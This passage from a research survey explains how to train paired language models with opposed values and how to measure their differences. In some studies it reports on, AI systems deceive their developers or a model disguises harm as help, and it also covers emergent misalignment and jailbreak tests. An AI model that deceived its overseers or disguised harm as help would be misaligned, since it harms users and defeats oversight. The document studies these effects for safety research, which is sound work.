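Outside the training game, the agents matched theory less closely. In a trust game, where one player can return part of an investment or keep everything, the self-interested agent returned money 55% of the time, though a purely self-interested player would never do so. The moral agent returned it 88% of the time. Fitting a more general utility function to the agents' choices gave a *κ* of 0.17 for the self-interested agent and 0.41 for the moral one. The values used to compute the training examples were 0 and 0.5,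 so the agents were less than half as far apart as intended. The paper treats these estimates as summaries of behaviour and notes that *κ* is hard to estimate when an agent expects others to act as it does.

The training data could also have been better matched. The researchers selected most of each agent's games because its best strategy in them differed from those of other types of player, so the two agents probably trained on different payoffs. The moral agent's system prompt also stated its *κ*. Solving the same games under both utility functions and using the same system prompt for both agents would remove these differences.

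### Rival scoring rules

In reinforcement learning, the siblings can train on the same prompts and differ only in how their answers are scored. *MoralReason* does this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each dilemma, the model writes a group of four answers, and a rule scores them. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and usually dividing by the standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all four answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from that dilemma.

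The scoring rule in *MoralReason* gives 3 points for choosing the action that matches the target theory, −1 for choosing another and −3 if the choice is unclear. Suppose two of four answers spare a wounded enemy soldier who will soon fight again, and two kill him. The dataset labels killing as the utilitarian choice and sparing him as the deontological one. The utilitarian rule gives the killing answers 3 points and the others −1. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 2, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The deontological rule reverses the signs. If two siblings started with these same four answers, their first training steps would be exactly opposite, as with mirrored preference pairs. After that, each sibling would train on its own answers, so they would no longer share the same training text.

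In practice the rules weren't exact opposites. The training dilemmas were those on which utilitarian, deontological and virtue ethics didn't all agree, so the utilitarian and deontological choices could still match on some of them. Each rule also awarded 0.3 points per keyword associated with its theory, up to a total of 2. A response with the wrong choice could earn at most 1 point however many keywords it used, so the keywords couldn't outweigh the choice. But they directly rewarded the siblings for using different vocabulary, which might affect a conversation partner independently of the siblings' values.

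The pretrained-only base model first learned a reasoning format from examples of all three theories, then was trained on 119 dilemmas for each target theory. The utilitarian model scored 0.964 and the deontological model 0.657 on 50 unseen dilemmas, which the paper calls out-of-distribution although they come from the same collection. Training towards virtue ethics did not improve on the base model's score of 0.586.

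These scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, chosen using the same 50 dilemmas, so they probably overstate how well the models would do on new ones. The utilitarian model peaked at step 150, the end of training, while the deontological model peaked at step 75 and then declined. If a researcher used both peaks, one model would have trained twice as long as the other, but using step 150 for both would give a weaker deontological model.

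The utilitarian model's 0.964 is a relative score, so it also doesn't mean that the model made the utilitarian choice in 96.4% of the dilemmas. For each theory, *MoralReason* calculates how often the model chose the recommended actions, then converts the three rates into scores that add up to 1, using a formula that can magnify the gaps between them. The model's other two scores were 0.014 and 0.022. Since no rate can exceed 1, scores this far apart are possible only if the formula was set to magnify the gaps considerably. The raw rates would be more informative for comparing siblings.

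### Reward models with values of their own

Few values can be scored by a simple rule, so a researcher might instead train two reward models on mirrored preferences and use one for each sibling. Training only one and multiplying its scores by −1 would fit the swapped labels equally well, but it could teach the second sibling to write nonsense, because any nonsense the first model scored low would now score high. It is safer to train both reward models on the swapped pairs plus some ordinary comparisons between good and bad writing, labelled the same way for both.

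Reward models also inherit values from the language models they are built on. Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models based on Llama or Gemma. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. The Gemma-based models' ten top-scoring tokens included, on average, five words about relationships, such as "Love", and none about individual achievement or freedom. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 words about relationships and 2.33 about individual achievement or freedom.

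To test whether this came from the preference data, the researchers trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. In further runs, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 pairs.

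Two rival reward models should therefore share a base. Otherwise the siblings may differ over freedom and love in an experiment about promises. Both reward models will still inherit the base's values, which may reinforce one specification and work against the other. A few thousand preference pairs, as in the studies above, would be too few to override those values.

The same paper describes a way to find what separates two siblings. By the reasoning behind DPO, the log ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one model into the other. The researchers weighted this ratio by how probable each token was, so that tokens neither model would use didn't dominate. When they compared Llama with Gemma on the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" was at one extreme and a formatting mark was at the other, next to "Love". Comparing two siblings this way might likewise show that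 they differ more in formatting than in values.

### How much each method makes a model forget

Any of these methods can damage abilities the base model already had, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. They trained dozens of versions on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with the same prompts for both methods, then tested older abilities such as general knowledge and programming. These abilities stayed nearly unchanged as the new skill improved under reinforcement learning, but declined under supervised fine-tuning, most sharply after training on mathematics.

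The best predictor of forgetting was how far fine-tuning had moved a model from its base, measured by KL divergence on the new task. This accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. Reinforcement learning tends to keep the divergence low because the model learns from its own answers, which were already fairly likely under the base model. Supervised training can move the model towards text it would hardly ever have produced. Supervised training on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning itself, so the choice of text seems to matter more than the algorithm.

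*Retaining by Doing (2025)* also found more forgetting with supervised training than with reinforcement learning. In a simplified simulation, reinforcement learning did better when the starting distribution had several peaks, but supervised training did better when it had only one. The paper argues that language models are more like the case with several peaks, so reinforcement learning's advantage is likely but not guaranteed.

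Neither comparison involved training values, but *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting (2026)* comes closer. It fine-tuned models on school mathematics with a range of settings and found that their safety and helpfulness scores fell as the KL divergence grew, though they fell less in larger models. Fine-tuning siblings again, for instance to make their formatting match, could therefore remove some of their trained values.

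For a matched pair, whether the siblings forget equally matters more than how much they forget. Mirrored DPO starts well, because small steps of equal size in opposite directions produce almost the same KL divergence from the base. But Shenfeld and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to training a model on its own answers. DPO on a fixed set of pairs doesn't do this, so it may cause as much forgetting as supervised training. Having the base model write both answers in each pair, prompted once for each specification, might help. The researcher can also measure each sibling's KL divergence from the base on the training prompts, and stop training or choose checkpoints where the two divergences are about equal.

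## Training siblings from rival constitutions

A researcher who has two constitutions but no preference data can use a larger model to write training answers for each constitution separately, then train each sibling to imitate one set. This method suits values that no simple rule could score. But unlike siblings trained on mirrored preference pairs, these siblings train on different text, so how well they match depends on how the larger model produces the two sets of answers.

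### Critique and revision

Del Pinal and colleagues trained their four siblings by critique and revision, a procedure taken from Anthropic's Constitutional AI method. They generated the drafts by giving harmful prompts to a helpful-only Mistral-7B that they had fine-tuned on Alpaca. For the prompt about ruining a co-worker's reputation, the draft listed more than 35 suggestions, beginning with gossip and false accusations.

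The reviser, Hermes 3, criticised and rewrote each draft in three rounds, using one constitution at a time. The siblings never train on the constitution or the critiques, so they have to learn the ethical theory from the final answers.

The extra rounds made the answers more distinctive. After one round, the consequentialist answer still contained the line that harm is never the right path. The final version argues that ruining a reputation does more harm than good and erodes trust within the team. The final deontological answer appeals to the co-worker's dignity and to the rule against using people as means. These two answers are almost the same length, at 111 and 112 words, while the virtuous answer has 84 words and the subordinate one 95. One prompt is weak evidence of average length, but a researcher can count the words in all the answers before training.

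All four revisions start from the same draft, which could help keep their content and layout similar. The shared draft can't have helped much here, because the reviser had to throw away a list of ways to sabotage a colleague. On a prompt like the pharmacist's, the draft would contain facts and options that both revisions could keep.

Harmful prompts are also a poor way to teach obedience, because the subordinate sibling's safety examples mostly show it declining to do what the user asks. In one example, the user asked how to ruin a reputation, and the draft obeyed. The reviser, working from the subordinate constitution, wrongly objected that the draft's aim had no basis in what the user wanted. The constitution gives a better reason to refuse, since it requires obedience only to lawful and reasoned commands.

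Each sibling is a LoRA adapter on the same frozen helpful-only model. The adapters have rank 64 (a higher rank means more added weights) and a scaling factor of 128, and they change only the query and value matrices in the attention layers. Each sibling trained on 900 of its 1,000 examples, in batches of eight, for three passes at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This comes to about 340 steps for every sibling, however long its answers are. Training all the models in the study took only a few hours on an A100 graphics processor, so a researcher could train each sibling with several seeds, though the paper describes only one adapter for each combination of constitution and prompts.

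### What the four siblings learned

Del Pinal and colleagues tested safety with 240 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection. They sampled five answers to each request and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether each answer was harmful. They tested ethical outlook with 100 statements about deontology, 100 about utilitarianism, 100 about virtue ethics and 60 about deference to authority. The same judge decided whether each reply sided with the statement's outlook, opposed it or took no clear position.

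The table gives the results as percentages. The four middle columns show how often each model's answers favored an outlook. The last column covers all 360 statements and is calculated from the published rates of agreement and disagreement.

| Model | Harmful answers | Deontology | Utilitarianism | Virtue ethics | Deference | No clear position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only start | 92 | 63 | 61 | 93 | 57 | 6 |
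| Consequentialist | 8 | 13 | 82 | 72 | 43 | 12 |
| Deontological | 6 | 63 | 16 | 80 | 53 | 14 |
| Virtuous | 4 | 69 | 59 | 90 | 45 | 11 |
| Subordinate | 16 | 30 | 25 | 42 | 33 | 66 |

The virtuous sibling was the safest and the subordinate sibling was the least safe. The other two did not differ significantly. The significance tests treat the five answers to each request as independent, so they make small differences look more certain than they are.

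The consequentialist and deontological siblings differ widely in their agreement with both utilitarianism and deontology. Consequentialist training raised agreement with utilitarianism by 21 points and cut agreement with deontology by 50. Deontological training left agreement with deontology unchanged, and nearly all of its effect was to lower agreement with utilitarianism. The deontological sibling may therefore be better at rejecting utilitarianism than at defending deontology, which could affect how it argues.

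The size of the gap between siblings depended heavily on the choice of safety prompts. Del Pinal and colleagues trained two more versions of each sibling, replacing the mixed safety prompts with 500 about harassment or 500 about illegal acts. After training on harassment prompts, the deontological sibling sided with deontology 96% of the time, 64 percentage points more often than its consequentialist counterpart. Their gap on utilitarianism was 49 points. With prompts about illegal acts, the gaps were 38 and 15 points, although the constitutions, the reviser and the number of examples were the same. Some of this variation may be chance, since each result comes from a single training run.

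The subordinate sibling hedged on two thirds of the statements, about twelve times as often as the starting model. Its constitution doesn't seem to make this inevitable. The version trained on harassment prompts hedged on only 9% of statements and sided with deference on 68%, up from 57% before training. The version trained on prompts about illegal acts hedged on 4% and sided with deference on 63%. A researcher whose sibling hedges this often could therefore try different prompts or another seed before rewriting the constitution. The consequentialist and deontological siblings in the table hedged about equally often, which makes them a better pair for a debate.

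Neither the paper nor its appendices report any test of general capability or measurement of response length. Answers in the reported tests would only partly show length, because the researchers cut them off at 256 tokens in the safety test and at 80 in the test of ethical outlook.

### Training a character in two stages

Open Character Training, Maiya and colleagues' method, begins with a handwritten constitution of about ten first-person statements. The one for the humorous character includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers adjusted the wording after testing early models. For a matched pair, both constitutions should get the same amount of adjustment, or one sibling's will be better tested than the other's.

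In the first stage, a teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers prompts in character. Its system prompt presents the traits as the teacher's own goals and states that the teacher doesn't disclose them. The teacher's private reasoning begins with a prewritten sentence about wanting the response to fit those traits. The student model, such as Llama 3.1 8B, answers the same prompts without any instructions. DPO then trains the student with the teacher's answers as chosen and the student's own as rejected, so the student learns to express the traits without a system prompt.

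Maiya and colleagues set *β* to 0.1 and added two terms to the DPO loss. The first is a per-token KL penalty, for stability. The second, with a weight of 0.1, rewards the model for making the chosen answers more probable in absolute terms, because the plain DPO loss can fall even when the chosen and rejected answers both become less probable.

Two siblings trained this way have the same rejected answers but different chosen ones. Both learn whatever distinguishes the teacher's writing from the student's, including its layout. When asked about a neighbour's barking dog, the original Llama wrote a numbered list with bold headings, while after the first stage the nonchalant version wrote three chatty paragraphs. If both siblings lose the lists, they still match in layout. But they may differ in more than values if the teacher's style changes with the character it plays, for instance if it writes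 more as one than as the other.

A researcher could instead have the teacher answer each prompt as both characters, then use DPO to train each sibling to prefer its own character's answer over the other's. The siblings would then no longer learn the difference between teacher and student, but the teacher's two answers would need to match closely in length and accuracy.

The second stage is supervised fine-tuning on 12,000 transcripts that the model writes after the first stage. It produces 10,000 of them by responding 1,000 times to each of ten prompts about its own character. One prompt asks for a long Wikipedia-style biography of the model, and another asks for a letter to an earlier version of it. The other 2,000 transcripts are ten-turn conversations between two copies of the model. The system prompt gives the copies complete freedom in half of these conversations and invites them to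 reflect on themselves in the other half.

The model has the list of traits in its context while it writes, but the researchers remove the list from the training data, so the model learns to write the same way without it. The transcripts also contain details that are not in the constitution. For example, the nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

Both stages use adapters of rank 64 with a scaling factor of 128, and batches of 32. The first stage trains on about 6 million tokens and the second on about 8 million, each in one pass. The researchers then merge the two adapters into one. The paper gives the learning rate as 5⁻⁵, which is probably a misprint for 5 × 10⁻⁵, a value about one-sixth as large.

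### What self-written text does to a matched pair

The self-written stage makes a character more persistent. In the test where the original model writes the first reply and the fine-tuned version writes the next, adding this stage raised the classifier's F1 score from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma 3 4B, similar to the improvement for Llama. A language model judge also rated the responses more coherent than those from the first stage alone in 75% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the base model.

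One of the paper's examples is a request for a haiku. The original Llama wrote about snow and moonlight, as it did almost every time. The humorous version still wrote about snowflakes after the first stage, but after the second it made a joke comparing its thoughts to popcorn.

The models with both stages also had more than twice as much training, so these comparisons don't show that the improvement comes from the text being self-written. Maiya and colleagues suggest testing this by varying the amount and source of the text. If transcripts written by the teacher worked equally well, a matched pair could use them, and the text for both siblings would at least have the same author.

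For now, this stage deepens each sibling's character but makes the two less closely matched. Both siblings respond to the same ten prompts, but each writes its own answers, and in the free conversations each chooses its own subjects. For example, one pair of sarcastic copies discussed in great detail what it is like to watch paint dry. A consequentialist sibling might spend its conversations on public health while a deontological one discusses promises, and they would then differ in what they had practised as well as in their values.

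The second stage can also amplify side effects of the first. If the first stage makes one sibling slightly wordier or more hesitant, its transcripts will probably be too, and the second stage will train it on them. Repetition is another risk. Maiya and colleagues found the reflections much less varied than the conversations, and report that including the conversations made the trained models' output less repetitive. This stage might do more harm to a sibling whose character always says the same things about itself.

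The self-written conversations could also distort influence experiments, because each sibling talks to a partner that shares its values. Training on 2,000 such conversations could make a sibling more inclined to agree with any AI partner, or less prepared to defend its position against one. The training data keep a system prompt that describes the user as an identical AI system, so a similar prompt in the experiment might trigger any such tendency. Maiya and colleagues didn't test how their models respond to a partner that disagrees.

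However, Shenfeld and colleagues found that models tend to forget less when they train on text they were already likely to write. The self-written stage comes close to this, although the model has a list of traits when it writes the text and must later work without that list. This stage may therefore damage older abilities less than training on the same amount of text from a teacher would.

Several precautions would limit the drift. A researcher could give both siblings the same opening conversation topics, then select transcripts of similar length so that the two sets have the same number of tokens. The researcher could also save a copy of each sibling after the first stage and compare the pair before and after the second. If the gap in, say, response length widens while the values hardly change, the earlier versions make a better pair. A neutral sibling trained through the same two stages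 would show which changes come from the procedure.

### Putting the values in before instruction-tuning

The siblings so far all branch from a model that already follows instructions. They could also branch earlier, during pretraining. One option is midtraining, the final part of pretraining, when developers lower the learning rate and often switch to better data. Values learned earlier might be more deeply rooted, since they would appear in many more contexts during training.

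In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of introducing the same values at different stages of training. They took about 10% of the documents in a pretraining corpus and had a language model write a first-person reflection on each, based on a constitution. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half harmless. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and appeared at random points in the documents, after a marker that also introduces the assistant's replies in later training. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, one only in midtraining, one in both stages, and a control in neither. All were then fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations. The larger models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens.

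The comparison is unusually well controlled. The model with reflections throughout kept the control's document order. The midtraining model saw the annotated documents again but learned only from the reflections, so the two models learned from exactly the same tokens overall. This design would also suit rival constitutions, because a researcher could insert reflections based on each at the same points in the same documents. Minder and colleagues used only one constitution, so their results show how timing affects the strength of values, but not whether opposed models would match.

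The timing of the reflections had a large effect on the models' values. On moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered, the model with reflections throughout training chose the misaligned option 19 percentage points less often than the midtraining model. For smaller models of 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the advantage was only about 4 points. The larger model with reflections throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the midtraining model, like the control, ranked learning and creativity highest. After further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, all the models lost some of their values, but those with reflections from the start stayed ahead.

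Minder and colleagues report that the models generally kept their capabilities, except for a small drop in the larger models that had reflections in midtraining. They suggest that the drop might be random variation, or that representing the persona took up capacity that would otherwise have held factual knowledge. If the second explanation is right, two constitutions that take different amounts of capacity to represent could produce siblings with different amounts of knowledge.

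Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to an opposed pair in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. To one model's data, they added invented news articles, stories and research papers in which AI systems face a high-stakes decision and act as their developers would want. In the documents added for another model, the AI systems act against their developers, for example by deceiving them. The additions made up about 1% of the data. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned.

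On scenarios like those in the documents, the model with the well-behaved examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 51% for the model with the badly behaved examples and 45% for a model with no additions. Most of the difference between the first two models therefore came from the well-behaved examples. On scenarios from sources that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 6%, 40% and 40%, so the badly behaved examples made no difference there.

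Identical instruction-tuning and preference training then removed much of the contrast. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model without additions chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, and the model with the well-behaved examples chose it 9% of the time. The model with the badly behaved examples chose it less often than the model without additions, so it was less than 25 points from the model with the well-behaved examples. Training models on opposed data early on therefore doesn't guarantee that they will end up opposed.

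Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents late, either in midtraining or in a further billion tokens of pretraining afterwards. These models were true siblings, because they shared all 500 billion tokens of earlier training. In tests before instruction-tuning, adding documents late had larger effects than adding them throughout training, with about a tenth as much added text. Adding the misalignment documents late also increased misaligned choices, and this increase persisted through the later training.

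The capability results favour late branching as well. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the model without additions scored 0.49, the one with well-behaved examples throughout scored 0.45, and both late versions scored 0.47. Differences were larger on some individual benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the model with additions throughout scored 0.74, against 0.85 without additions and 0.83 for the late versions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the late versions did worst, scoring 0.47 against 0.51 with additions throughout and 0.53 without additions. Tice and colleagues note that a different order of training data may have contributed, and they lacked the resources to repeat runs to measure chance variation.

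The main capability comparison leaves out the model trained on misalignment documents. It shows how much capability is lost by adding well-behaved examples rather than nothing, but not whether the two opposed models were equally capable, as a matched pair must be.

### How early to branch

The two pretraining studies reached different results on how much an early start helps. Minder and colleagues found that reflections in midtraining hardly changed the models' values, while Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from late additions. The studies differ in many ways that might explain this. For example, Minder and colleagues used first-person reflections on ordinary documents, while Tice and colleagues used stories about AI systems, many of them about the situations in the test. In small-scale trials, Minder and colleagues also found that third-person reflections did little to make a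 model follow the constitution, so the form of the text seems to matter.

Early branching makes it harder to match the siblings. When the values enter at the start of pretraining, the models share their initial weights and most of their documents but no trained base model, so they aren't siblings in the sense used here. They then process hundreds of billions of tokens separately, and small differences in what they learn can accumulate. The siblings of Del Pinal and colleagues each trained on only 900 examples after branching. A researcher can repeat training that short many times to see how much siblings vary by chance, whereas each pretraining run of Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors.

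The cleanest design would insert rival values early and then give both siblings the same neutral instruction-tuning, but this would probably weaken the values' effect. Minder and colleagues found that the values affected the assistant's choices in moral dilemmas only when the fine-tuning conversations expressed the same persona as the reflections. With ordinary answers to the same prompts, much of the benefit disappeared. Rival siblings would therefore probably need different fine-tuning data as well, which could introduce more unintended differences between them.

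The extra depth may also be of little use in an influence experiment, which doesn't change the siblings' weights. The siblings' values need to survive a partner's arguments. Surviving further training is no great advantage unless the researcher plans to fine-tune the siblings again. The closest evidence from Minder and colleagues is their test of jailbreaks, attempts to talk a model into complying with harmful requests, some of which used persuasion or repeated tries. Reflections in midtraining worked at least as well in this test as reflections from the start. But refusing a harmful request is different from defending a moral view, and neither pretraining study tested the latter.

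The models from these studies might also debate poorly. Minder and colleagues compared the probabilities their models gave to the options in each dilemma, partly because the models often hedged or refused when they wrote freely. Two such models could have clearly different values and still be unable to argue about them.

For most influence experiments, it therefore makes sense to branch from a shared instruction-tuned model and add the self-written stage only if the values fade during conversation. If they still fade, the next thing to try is brief further pretraining from one shared checkpoint, as in the billion-token version of Tice and colleagues. The researcher would then need to repeat the instruction-tuning for each sibling and check the pair on individual benchmarks, since siblings with the same average score could have lost different abilities.

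## Checking that the values differ as intended

The value contrast compares the siblings with each other, whereas most papers on value training compare a trained model with its base. On prompts where the two specifications conflict, a simple measure is

value contrast = *p*₁ − *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the share of prompts on which the first sibling gives the answer that suits the first specification, and *p*₂ is the share on which the second sibling gives the same answer. If a consequentialist sibling breaks a promise in order to help more people in 85% of dilemmas and a deontological sibling does so in 25%, the contrast is 60 percentage points. If the base model broke the promise in 75% of them, 50 of those 60 points come from the deontological sibling's change from the base. Refusals and hedged answers suit neither specification, so it is best to count them separately.

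### What a model says, chooses and does

The quickest test is to ask a model about itself. The statements about ethical outlook that Del Pinal and colleagues used are close to this, since the model reports whether it would say each one. But self-reports can mislead. Maiya and colleagues cite research that found only a weak correlation between what models report about their character and how people perceive it. Giving a model a character by prompt mainly changed its reports, not its behaviour. Self-reports still have some value. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) note in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* that earlier work found a correlation between harmful behaviour and self-assessment in misaligned models. Self-reports are least useful for siblings that went through the self-written stage of Open Character Training. That stage trains them to describe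 themselves, so a fitting self-description may only reflect that training.

A researcher can instead give the model many choices between two options and infer its values from what it picks. Minder and colleagues ranked 16 values for each model from its choices in dilemmas, then checked the ranking against their constitution. The constitution doesn't explicitly rank its values, so they sorted the 16 values into three tiers, which settled the order of 80 of the 120 pairs. The two models with reflections from the start of pretraining agreed with this order on 75% and 65% of the 80 pairs, and the other models on 28% to 32%. Guessing would give 50%, so the other models had largely the opposite priorities. Minder and colleagues took the 16 values from another study and had to force some of them to fit the constitution. The same check could show whether each of two sibling models has a ranking that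 fits its own constitution better than it fits the other model's constitution.

A model's choices between options may not predict how it acts when it writes freely or carries out a task. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on constitutions that included a preference for American companies and a rule against harm. The trained models almost always chose an American company over a foreign one, which the original model rarely did. But in a simulated workplace test, two of the three trained models took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original, and the third did so about as often. A researcher who tested only the choices would have thought that the models had adopted the whole constitution.

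An influence experiment depends on what the sibling models write in conversation, so their behaviour is the most important thing to check. It is also the hardest to score, because someone has to judge free text and may mistake a difference in tone for a difference in values.

### The trait-choice test

Maiya and colleagues designed a test of which traits a model chooses to show in its behaviour. A system prompt gives the model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one for the conversation without saying which. The model then answers an ordinary user's message from WildChat, and a judge model decides which trait the answer shows. They drew the traits at random from a list of about 150 and collected 25,000 judged responses, so each trait came up roughly 330 times.

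They converted the results to Elo scores, which come from chess. A trait's score rises when the model picks it over another, and rises more if the other had a high score. By convention, a gap of 400 points means the odds are ten to one that the model picks the higher-scoring trait. Running the test before and after training shows which traits the model has come to prefer and which it now avoids. After malevolent training, for example, Llama 3.1 8B preferred being argumentative and avoided being remorseful.

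The wording of the instruction could affect the choice, so Maiya and colleagues repeated the test with three versions, asking the model to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, the one that felt most like its own, or one at random. A preference that appears even when the model is told to choose at random is probably a habit, not an attempt to give the answer the tester wants.

Training made the preferences stronger and more alike across base models. Before training, Qwen was more methodical and formal, Llama more colloquial and Gemma more excitable. The average rank correlation between the three models' trait scores rose from 0.44 to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, so training largely overrode the differences between the bases.

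The listed traits describe ways of interacting, which limits the test's use for a matched pair. A consequentialist and a deontologist could both be supportive and methodical. To measure how their values differ, a researcher would have to replace the adjectives with opposing considerations, such as keeping a promise and helping more people. GLM 4.5 Air also both wrote the training answers and served as the judge, so its judgments might have favored its own version of each trait. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can introduce bias and circularity, and recommend adding human raters and other judges.

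### Models that judge each other

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to score behaviour against any written constitution without an answer key. Models in a group take turns judging and being judged. Two models respond to a scenario without being told what the test is about. A third model, the only one shown the constitution, comments on each response separately, then picks the one that fits the constitution better or declares a tie. The judge isn't told which models wrote the responses. It compares them in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

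From thousands of these comparisons, a statistical model estimates a trust matrix *T*. The entry *T*ᵢⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly judge *i* favours the responses of model *j*, and each judge's entries add up to 1. The final scores *t* satisfy

*t*ⱼ = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ

A model's score is therefore the average trust it receives, with more weight on judges that score well. For easier reading, Chang and colleagues convert this to an Elo score of 1500 + 400 log₁₀(*N t*ⱼ), where *N* is the number of models. An average model gets 1500, and a model with ten times as much trust gets 1900.

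The weighting assumes that a model whose behaviour fits a constitution better is also a better judge of fit. Chang and colleagues consider this plausible for kindness but less so for plain speaking. They report that the judgments agreed closely with those of human raters. The method also recovered the ranking of models on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, without access to the correct answers.

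### Eleven characters on eleven constitutions

*Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) used EigenBench on the eleven characters of Maiya and colleagues, in versions trained from the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B. It scored every character on every constitution, using 200 moral dilemmas per constitution. It also included Qwen without character training and three larger commercial models, partly to provide some competent judges.

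Training on a constitution raised a model's score on that constitution by an average of 156 Elo points over the untrained model, or about two and a half times the trust. The gain was 241 points for sycophancy, 226 for humour and 223 for the mathematical character, but only 15 for goodness, the character that Maiya and colleagues call flourishing. The paper attributes this small gain to Qwen's developers having already trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest, which left little room for improvement.

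Two siblings trained with the same recipe can therefore hold their values with unequal strength. The Elo gains don't measure this exactly, because each constitution had its own run and the dilemmas suit some constitutions better than others (few moral dilemmas call for poetry, for example). Siblings can also differ greatly when one of them gained little over the base. Every character except goodness, including the loving one, scored below the untrained model on the goodness constitution, and goodness training lowered the score on the loving constitution. A goodness sibling and a loving sibling would differ on both constitutions, even though one of them barely improved on its own constitution.

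Siblings can also differ on values that nobody meant to change. The model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the untrained model on the misalignment constitution, while the model trained on that constitution scored 115 points above it. The misalignment-trained model also gained 52 points on sarcasm. A researcher who paired a sarcastic sibling with a sincere one to study humour might find that the two also differ in ill will.

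The comparison between 140 and 115 is uncertain. A model following the misalignment constitution would disguise harm as help, and judges may miss the harm when the disguise works. They might also mistake a sarcastic tone for malice, in which case part of the effect would come from style. When the researchers used a system prompt to produce sarcasm, judges read it as an obvious performance and the link with misalignment disappeared. The paper also warns that a badly misaligned model may not be a good judge of anything, which undermines the weighting, and suggests giving all judges equal weight for such constitutions.

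It is unclear which models the study tested. The main text says it used the adapters Maiya and colleagues released, which combine both stages of training. The appendix says the main comparison used checkpoints from the end of DPO, the first stage, and lists adapters of rank 16 instead of 64. The results may therefore describe characters trained only with the first stage.

A smaller experiment in the same paper measured how much a system prompt can change a trained character. It combined three trained characters (loving, sarcastic and misaligned) with three prompts describing the same characters. Training accounted for 78.5% of the variation in scores and the prompt for 21.5%, leaving out any variation that depends on a particular combination of character and prompt. These figures cover only three constitutions, and training's share ranged from 95.2% on the loving constitution to 42.6% on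 the misalignment one. A loving prompt removed most of the malice from the misaligned model, while the loving model stayed loving under every prompt. In a debate between those two, the misaligned model might give way more often just because its character is easier to change with a prompt.

Chang and colleagues had earlier found almost the reverse split, with 79% of the variation due to the prompt and 21% to the model. But they prompted five companies' ordinary models, none of which had been trained towards the values in the test.

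It would be safer not to use the siblings in a matched pair as judges. If both took part, the consequentialist sibling would get extra weight on the consequentialist constitution, and the deontological sibling would get extra weight on the deontological constitution. If each also favoured answers like its own, the measured difference between them would be too large. Using several outside judges with equal weights, and checking them against human ratings on a sample, would avoid this. Scoring the pair on a range of other constitutions would help find unintended differences.

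### Making the siblings equally firm

Equal amounts of training don't guarantee equally firm values. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say? (2026)* compared models fine-tuned on bad medical advice and similar data with models fine-tuned to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace. Even with the same base model, number of examples and training settings, the models trained on bad advice defended their claims more often when challenged.

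One remedy is to save checkpoints of each sibling at regular intervals during training and pair those of equal strength. Strength can mean how often a sibling gives the answer its own specification recommends on conflict prompts. In the earlier example, that is 85% for the consequentialist sibling and 75% for the deontological one, so an earlier consequentialist checkpoint might be a better match. It also helps to measure how often each sibling keeps its answer after a neutral challenge such as "Are you sure?", because two siblings can give their recommended answers equally often at first but differ in how readily they change them when challenged.

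The researcher should choose the checkpoints on one set of prompts, the validation set, and then measure the contrast on another. Suppose each sibling has ten checkpoints and the validation set has 200 prompts. At a rate of 80%, each estimate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and the gap between two siblings has a standard error of about 4. Among the hundred pairings, some will look equal by luck. The final test gives a fair estimate only if the researcher hasn't used it to choose the checkpoints. The scores in *MoralReason* don't meet this condition.

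Choosing checkpoints this way often means that one sibling has trained for longer, and longer training can have side effects. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, much of the loving character's gain in lovingness came early, and some checkpoints from the middle of DPO scored higher than the final one, but the scores on other constitutions kept changing. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found something similar for emergent misalignment. Across more than a million responses, broad misbehaviour appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had learned the task, and stopping early avoided it. The sibling that trained for longer might therefore have side effects that the other lacks.

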